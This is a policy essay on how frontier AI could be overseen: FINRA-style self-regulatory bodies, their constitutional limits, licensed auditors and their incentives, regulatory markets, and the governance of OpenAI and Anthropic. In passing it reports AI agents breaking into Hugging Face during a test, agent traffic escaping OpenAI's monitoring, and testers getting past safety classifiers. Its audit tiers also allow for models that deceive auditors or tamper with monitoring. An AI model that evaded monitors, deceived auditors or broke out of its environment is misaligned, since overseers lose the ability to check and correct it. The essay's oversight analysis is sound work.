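Inspectors with security clearances then test whether people without scientific training get further towards making a pathogen with the model than without it. The developer adds classifiers that block dangerous questions. Testers find a way around them within a day, so the body refuses to approve the release and asks for stronger safeguards.

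The developer objects that the test exaggerates the danger because the testers were more skilled than a likely attacker. This complaint could well be reasonable, since such tests are uncertain. The body first tries to settle the dispute. For example, it might let the developer offer the model to approved laboratories, with extra monitoring of their use, while the developer works on the classifiers.

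Suppose the developer rejects the settlement and releases the model to everyone. Thomas's April design would have let the private body suspend the model and fine the company. His July version leaves suspensions and large fines mainly to the government supervisor. If the private body did nothing, the supervisor could bring a case itself and punish the body for neglecting its duty. The developer could appeal a ruling against it to the body's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

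An appeal could take months, and the law would have to settle whether the model stayed available in the meantime. A federal appeals court suggested in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the case. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes fixed deadlines for the agency's review and rules on whether a developer could keep a model in use with temporary safeguards. If the developer had published the model's weights, a suspension would come too late, because anyone could already have copied them.

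In their early stages, the other designs would do much less to prevent the release of the same model. Under Google's design, the developer would sign a statement that it had followed its own framework, and an auditor might find out months later that it had not. Under Hassabis's voluntary review, the body could report a failed test after 30 days, and the developer could still release the model.

### What the Constitution allows

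In American law, the private nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can give to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld another coal law, under which industry boards proposed prices but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. A supervised self-regulatory body has to resemble the second scheme.

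The legal limits on such a body's power are still uncertain. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against a private body that regulates horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject its rules but not rewrite them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to rewrite them. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the horse-racing body could lawfully enforce its rules. An AI body that wrote rules, inspected companies and stopped releases would probably face similar lawsuits from companies with more money to spend on them than the horse-racing body's opponents had.

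Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks the government supervision that the law requires could defeat the purpose of having a private body. A court may find that a loosely supervised body exercises public power without enough public control, but close supervision brings the delays of an ordinary agency. Finance moved toward close supervision. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door, but Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, and the SEC now reviews far more of what private regulators do.

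Frazier still wants private experts involved. In the abstract of his paper, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that existing government systems are unsuited to detecting the risks of advanced models. He proposes several private bodies, each answering to an agency that knows its subject. A body for cyber risks might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The private bodies would develop and run tests, but the agency would make any decision to punish a company or block a model, or promptly review it before it took effect.

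This division would make the legal problem easier, but it could leave gaps. No existing agency specialises in models that escape their developers' control, and a model might combine hacking with biology in a way that neither body tested. Frazier proposes that a federal centre set a common minimum standard and define which models count as frontier. That centre would probably also need to test for loss of control.

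Presidents have also gained more power over the supervisor. Since the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a Federal Trade Commission member whom Trump had fired, a president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that the private board is now better protected from politics than a supposedly independent agency. Only the board could remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

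I think this protection is weaker than Thomas suggests. A president who controls the supervisor can have it reject the board's rules, veto its new members or overturn its decisions. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons and let courts review disputes, which would at least make interference visible. The board's independence also depends on courts continuing to treat it as private. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down job protections for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, after treating that nominally private board as part of the government. A court might treat a powerful AI regulator the same way.

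### Five questions about the design

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for CFR, the foreign-policy think tank, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but identify five unresolved problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

They compare the independence of a body funded by AI companies with that of the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Steele (2026) also draws on financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* and allows private regulators only a narrow role. The body would have perhaps a dozen members, so each AI company would also have far more influence over it than a broker has over FINRA.

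Thomas expects rivalry to limit capture, because each rule costs some companies more than others, so some developer will always want it enforced against a competitor. This is plausible when one company breaks a rule that the others keep, but rivalry gives less protection against a rule that is too weak for everyone, which all the members might prefer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore keep industry money out of defining "safe". They would instead have the companies pay for shared testing equipment and have institutions with a record of serving the public evaluate the models. They suggest pairing the research organisation RAND with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

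Measurement may be the hardest problem. Models become too capable for existing tests, results are often reported without a margin of error, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. Audits of processes achieved little in the chemical industry, but an auditor in the AI industry could go further by trying to defeat the monitoring. For instance, it could stage an attempt by a model to leave its test environment and check whether the monitoring detects it.

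Some of the body's reports might be military secrets, such as one on how a model found flaws in a power grid. FINRA never had this problem with its reports on brokers' accounts. Early access to every leading model would also make the body an obvious target for foreign spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. A small group with security clearances from the intelligence agencies could advise on threats without writing the tests. Google's plan to keep all audit reports confidential is a simpler way to protect secrets, but the public would not even get a rating.

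Foreign governments may not trust a body that American companies fund. Google hopes that other countries will sign agreements to recognise the body's approvals. In an interview on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Google's Kent Walker argues that the leading laboratories could agree on standards first and let other countries join later. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would give allied governments and public-interest groups seats from the start. Giving allied governments seats is compatible with Thomas's refusal to give foreign companies a vote, because those governments have no competing models to sell.

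The body's legitimacy at home also depends on which harms it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Thomas deliberately limits his proposed body to catastrophic risks and leaves jobs and copyright to others. That seems sensible for a new organisation with few experts, as long as Congress does not treat its approval of a model as proof that the model is harmless in other ways.

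The body would also need staff who can test models, and access to those models. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which industry funding could cover. Companies could lend the body staff to help draft rules, but its own employees would do the inspections. He also proposes that the body license companies' safety officers, so that an officer who approved a false test result could lose the licence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want contracts that commit companies to several years of both funding and access, including access to models in internal use, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. A law requiring access would be stronger, because a company could still refuse to renew a contract.

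### An agency that can block a release

Congress could skip the private body and create an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies the design, and the FAA can ground aircraft already in service. Axios described Amodei's plan as an "FAA for AI".

Anthropic's own *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is more cautious. It calls for some way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments and offers legislators a range of options. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But legislators could start with something lighter, and might require the agency to seek each remedy in court.

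One of the options would leave the agency much weaker than the FAA. It could act only if a developer had failed to publish a required report, used an unsuitable evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger, so it would have to let through a model that the developer and evaluator had both wrongly judged safe, as long as they had followed the correct procedure. Anthropic intends this limit to prevent officials from abusing their power, a fair concern after that summer's improvised export controls, which both Anthropic and OpenAI considered excessive.

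OpenAI's June proposal is even weaker because its government evaluator could not block a release, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains. Of the major developers' published plans, the compulsory second stage of Hassabis's plan is closest to the aviation model, although a private body would run the tests.

Aviation also shows that a government that regulates directly still needs industry's help and still risks capture. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress tightened the agency's control over the employees who act for it. A private body could have missed the same fault, and it would have needed government backing to ground the 737 MAX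 worldwide.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the advantages of an SRO, including industry funding, high pay and faster procedures, but argues that in practice it never does. Congress has come closer than he implies with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The office runs on fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, though its pay is far below $1 million a year. A public agency could therefore share an SRO's independence from annual budgets, but the SRO would still have an advantage in pay.

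A direct regulator would avoid most of the constitutional problems and could bind every developer without first making it a member. But the president would have more influence over its decisions and could press it to approve an ally's model or block a critic's. With a supervised SRO, the president would also have to overrule a private board that had published its reasons. I think that safeguard has some value, but not enough to justify giving the private board the final decision on a model that could kill thousands of people.

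Some preparation is possible without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust suits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could approve the participants' testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy only from developers that followed them. Thomas also proposes building the permanent supervisor around the centre, which has the most relevant expertise in government. But the centre was poorly prepared for that role in July 2026, when its director resigned after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic.

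## Can private auditors and licensed private regulators do the checking?

Whoever regulates frontier AI will need people who can go into a company and find out what it is doing. Private organisations could supply them without waiting for Congress, and the six companies in the September accord have promised to hire some by the end of the year. An auditor only reports what it finds, whereas a licensed private regulator would also write rules that its clients had to follow.

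### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditing a frontier developer. The auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms such as users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. Miles Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that could win business from them.

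Testing a model is only part of this work. A tester might spend three weeks asking a model for help with cyberattacks and correctly conclude that it can't offer much. But the company may have a more capable model that only its staff use. The company may also connect the tested model to new tools a week later, or protect its public product carefully while leaving the model's weights poorly guarded on the computers used to train it.

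An auditor would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. If a company's declared projects accounted for only 70 per cent of the computing power it used, for example, the auditor would ask what the rest was used for. Interviews with staff could show whether managers follow the written safety policy when a release is running late.

How much an auditor can establish depends on access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with very rough estimates of cost.

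| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| **Moderate** | Months | Partial view of models' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
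| **High** | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| **Very high** | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend at least limited assurance for all frontier AI, and moderate assurance soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. A moderate audit might cost about as much as Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs for a year, so money is a smaller obstacle to the lower two levels than having to let outsiders read a company's most valuable secrets. To protect those secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements,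 or on secure computers that also keep the company from seeing the auditors' tests.

### Who does this work now, and what have they seen?

Brundage and colleagues estimated that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had 15 to 20 staff, and METR had between 21 and 50. Britain's AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff. Most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, and those given access before a release rarely had more than a few weeks to test it.

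The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers also use outsiders to supply expertise or extra staff for their own testing. This can make a model safer, but it is not really a check, because the public learns little from it about whether the developer's claims are true.

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a research institute that also plans a few pilot audits. AVERI does not intend to become a large auditor.

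METR has probably seen more of AI companies' internal information than any other private evaluator. It reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by two Claude models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the limited level. METR has also read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

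METR got much deeper access when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, including their raw reasoning, and 1.2 million file fragments from their message board. Nobody could read all of that in time, so METR used AI to analyse it and spent roughly $400,000 in credits. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold during the investigation. METR could not be sure that its AI tools were describing the agents' conduct accurately, and it depended on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, for the capacity to run them.

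In the autumn, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how it monitors its agents. They found that up to 25 per cent of the traffic from agents built on its GPT-5.5-class and later models escaped monitoring, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026). Testing the models could not have revealed this, because the fault was in OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI redacted large parts of the 61-page report, so other experts cannot easily judge how serious the gaps were.

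OpenAI went further on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, to place assessors inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but points out that in September Altman had promised outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

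Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed over the terms. Apollo was to send six people for four months. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, Apollo has no regulator to appeal to. It can go ahead with the access it has, withdraw, or complain in public and risk not being invited back.

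### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. Refusing the company's money removes only part of this pressure, because the auditor still needs the company's permission to return. Some groups depend less on that permission. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone replying on Redwood's behalf wrote that a ban by the developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its survival. A commercial firm that depended on audit fees would be in a weaker position.

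Credit-rating agencies are a well-documented example. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its grades rose to the same level.

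The stakes grew when banks began to bundle home loans into securities. A bank could ask several agencies how they would grade a planned security, then hire the most generous. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and 83 per cent of them were later downgraded, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. Another cause, besides the fees, was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. An independent agency might have made the same mistake, but an agency that stood to lose business by being strict had little reason to look for that mistake.

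An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence, because it changed the auditors' incentives at randomly chosen factories. Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the regulator tried a different system at about half of 473 factories for two years.

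Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only for the factories in the new one, so how they reported depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

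The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of their changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. The experiment also took place under a regulator that received the reports and could close a factory, so honest audits might have achieved much less if they had gone only to the factory's owners.

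### What this means for the accord's auditors

Companies in the September accord choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, and can negotiate what the auditors examine. The accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system in that the audit results do not go to the government.

Desai, who heads the auditing firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its safety controls. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026)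 that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors.

Both firms have a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman already sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai discloses, and strict accreditation could favour established firms over a small research group that knows more about deceptive models. Their complaint is still reasonable. In Gujarat, a factory that wanted a false report could presumably hire someone cheaply to write it, and an honest auditor could not easily compete.

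But Desai's remedies may not go far enough. Gujarat already certified its auditors and limited how many consecutive years they could work for the same factory, yet most of the reports were still false. Auditors reported more honestly when the factories lost control over hiring and paying them and someone repeated the measurements. The six AI companies could copy much of this without a new law by paying into a common fund, letting an independent body assign the auditors, and having a second team repeat part of each audit.

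Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few competent auditors and many of them specialise. A second team could quickly repeat a count of the share of agents that a company monitors, but two good teams might honestly disagree about whether a model was hiding its abilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure.

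Brundage and colleagues also worry about companies paying their own auditors, and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They say insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead, but they do not yet recommend one. They also propose a body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

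Making audits compulsory would not solve the problem by itself. An Illinois law requires an audit of AI developers, but Bramwell argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the law describes a profession that does not exist. If demand grows faster than the number of competent auditors, companies will probably buy quick audits from firms that have little idea what to look for.

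### A market in regulation

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, want to give private firms a larger role. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop a proposal they first published in 2019. They think that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks are acceptable. Their solution is to divide the work:

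1. **Government sets the outcomes.** It might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI, or require self-driving cars to have reasonably few accidents.
2. **Private regulators apply for licences.** Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
3. **Companies must buy regulation.** A company can choose among the licensed regulators, but it cannot go without one.
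4. **Government checks the regulators.** It audits their results and can revoke a licence.

A private regulator would write its own detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise those that broke them. It could also invent better tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to reward regulators that achieve the required outcome at a lower cost to their clients. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, and governments could recognise one another's licences without first agreeing on a single set of rules.

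Competition could just as easily reward leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied more than 28 million vehicle emissions tests by private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer. Similarly, *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch won business from the two leading rating agencies, the leaders' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults.

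Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent this. A regulator that passes everyone should miss its required outcomes and lose its licence. This could work well for fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes. Until a lenient regulator's client helps someone make a biological weapon, the regulator's record looks the same as a strict one's. Government would have to judge regulators by something it could measure sooner, such as how often its own testers got past safeguards a regulator had approved. It would then need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark do not expect regulatory markets to suit every circumstance.

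### How should government reward a private regulator?

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses an evolutionary model, like the one in Han's earlier work on safety pledges, to study what would make private regulators do their job. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch tends to defeat itself. Companies learn to be careful when regulators are vigilant, so vigilant regulators catch nobody and earn no bounties. The regulators then have little reason to invest in better tests, and companies can become reckless again.

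The model supports paying regulators unless government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. A regulator can then earn a living even if all its clients are careful. But the scheme depends on government discovering what regulators missed, as the independent teams did in Gujarat. If government never checks, a regulator can collect the same payment for doing nothing.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds the public to a similar model. In the model, regulators do good work if government can identify and reward the effective ones, or if users trust AI products only when an effective regulator oversees them. For frontier AI, government is the more realistic judge, because most people who use a chatbot will never know who certified it, though a hospital might be able to compare regulators before it buys a model. These models leave out lobbying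 and secrecy, and they are most useful as a warning that incentives that look sensible can fail.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy regulation, which would take a law that many legislators may not support. Other versions are voluntary and offer companies that take part protection in court. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt. As introduced, it allowed the state's attorney general to license private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

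Ball (2025) makes a similar proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that joined a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If the body became too lenient, government could revoke its licence, and all its members would lose their protection. A developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with a bad reputation.

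In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman support independent verification organisations, which also appear in two of the bills before Congress. Government would license several of these organisations, much as in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, and the organisations would design and run the tests themselves. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods fell behind the technology. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this model.

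Hadfield and Freedman's model offers developers a smaller reward than the original SB 813 did. Under a bill in Ohio, a court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to verification, but an injured person could still win by showing that the developer had been careless. Hadfield and Freedman also expect insurers to charge verified developers less and large customers to insist on verification.

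Weak certification is more dangerous when it brings legal protection. A developer that buys a lenient audit today gets a flattering report but can still lose in court. If the audit also protected it from lawsuits, the developer would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the people it harmed would be less likely to be compensated. The danger is smaller if certification only creates a presumption in the developer's favor that victims can overturn, but they may need the company's internal records to do so. Giving them access to those records in court would matter nearly as much as the wording of the presumption.

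### Would the market turn into an SRO?

Thomas objects that schemes like these would turn into a self-regulatory organisation anyway. The industry's small size partly supports his objection. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often doubt an auditor's independence once a single client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A private regulator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent. With only about a dozen frontier developers, just one regulator could have enough clients if it did only frontier work. Government would probably also have to impose common standards to stop regulators from competing on leniency, and regulators would differ less as those standards became more detailed.

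Hadfield and Freedman answer that licensing separates their model from self-regulation, because government can withdraw a verifier's authority. That power distinguishes the model from a voluntary industry club, but less clearly from a supervised self-regulatory organization like FINRA, which also answers to a government agency. A better answer is that developers would have no seats on a verifier's board and no vote on its rules. Verifiers could also earn money from banks, hospitals and smaller AI companies, which would make them less dependent on a few large developers.

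Having several verifiers would also make the government's threat to close a bad one more credible, because it could move that verifier's clients to another. Closing the industry's only SRO would leave nobody to do the checking. But having several verifiers requires at least two organisations able to inspect a frontier developer thoroughly, and in late 2026 OpenAI's assessors were still arguing with the company over how much they could see.

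## Can company charters and investors hold AI companies to safety?

An auditor can warn a company's directors that a model is unsafe, but the directors decide what to do. In most American companies, shareholders elect the directors and expect them to make money. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead let a body with a public mission choose most or all of their directors. Some investors have also promised to use their influence to make AI companies more responsible.

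### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

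The law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, does not specify how much weight directors must give to profit or to the public mission. A board could delay a model for six months to study its risks, or release it at once on the reasoning that the revenue would pay for safety research. If the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will accept almost any balance that a sensible person might have struck, so the law protects directors who choose caution but rarely requires them to. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed Anthropic's governance, explains that this corporate form allows a board to pursue both profit and the public mission.

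Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone harmed by a model could sue over the injury but not over the directors' neglect of their mission. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion. At the $83 price of its November share sale, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A charity could now afford to sue Anthropic for neglecting safety, and a hedge fund could just as easily sue it for being too cautious. The charity would probably lose unless the directors had behaved very badly.

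A company can give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a for-profit business that the non-profit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the decision. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him.

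After OpenAI's board removed Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The board gave in within five days and Altman returned, while most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Many employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

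The board had full legal power, but it could not sustain its decision if the staff left for another company that was ready to hire them. Employees can press a company to be careful, as some did in 2026, but in 2023 they used their power to protect the chief executive from the board that was supposed to check him.

It is unclear how much the dispute had to do with safety. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors had thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The crisis is therefore good evidence about how much power such a board has, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it tried to stop a dangerous model.

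### The OpenAI Foundation after 2025

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return. The company first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business. It changed course after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

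The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI was a charity. The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with the company cites the office's responsibility to supervise charitable trusts and protect their assets. Delaware's review took more than a year and ended in a formal statement of no objection (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

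OpenAI accepted several conditions. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can review model development and stop a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, which is a much stricter duty than the usual duty to balance the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its own directors did not sit on the company's board.

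California required a majority of OpenAI's directors to be independent, meaning they were not employees and had no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the condition, as quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, lets the company's own board decide who qualifies. Obsolete considers the new controls weaker than those of the old non-profit, which in theory faced no pressure to make a profit, though it concedes that OpenAI had several scandals under the old arrangement.

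The overlap between the two boards is a more basic weakness. According to Fried, Altman chose the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's. Directors who approve a release as members of the company's board are unlikely to block it as members of the Foundation's. Robert Weissman, a critic quoted in the Inquirer, calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the non-profit has ever imposed its values on the business.

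The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. It owns about a quarter of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent, and has promised $25 billion for health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). If the safety committee delayed a valuable model, the Foundation might have less money to give away.

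A veto over releases also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The committee's power to review development might have helped if someone had told its members about the staff's security warnings.

Even so, the attorneys general can sue OpenAI if it breaks its agreement with them. No public official has a similar agreement with Anthropic, which was never a charity. OpenAI's charter is therefore partly a form of government regulation. Fried warns that the company may ask the states to relax it if the structure makes a share sale difficult.

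### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect a majority of the company's directors. The company added special voting rights for its founders when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It now has five classes of shares, two of which have only one share each.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
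| **A** | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| **F** (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| **T** (one share) | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

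The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them without anyone else's support. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

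The trust has five seats. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes to work there may hesitate to annoy its managers.

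According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. This keeps investors from filling the trust with their allies, but it also means that no one outside the trust can vote out an inattentive trustee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' careers support this reading, since none of them became known for work in AI safety.

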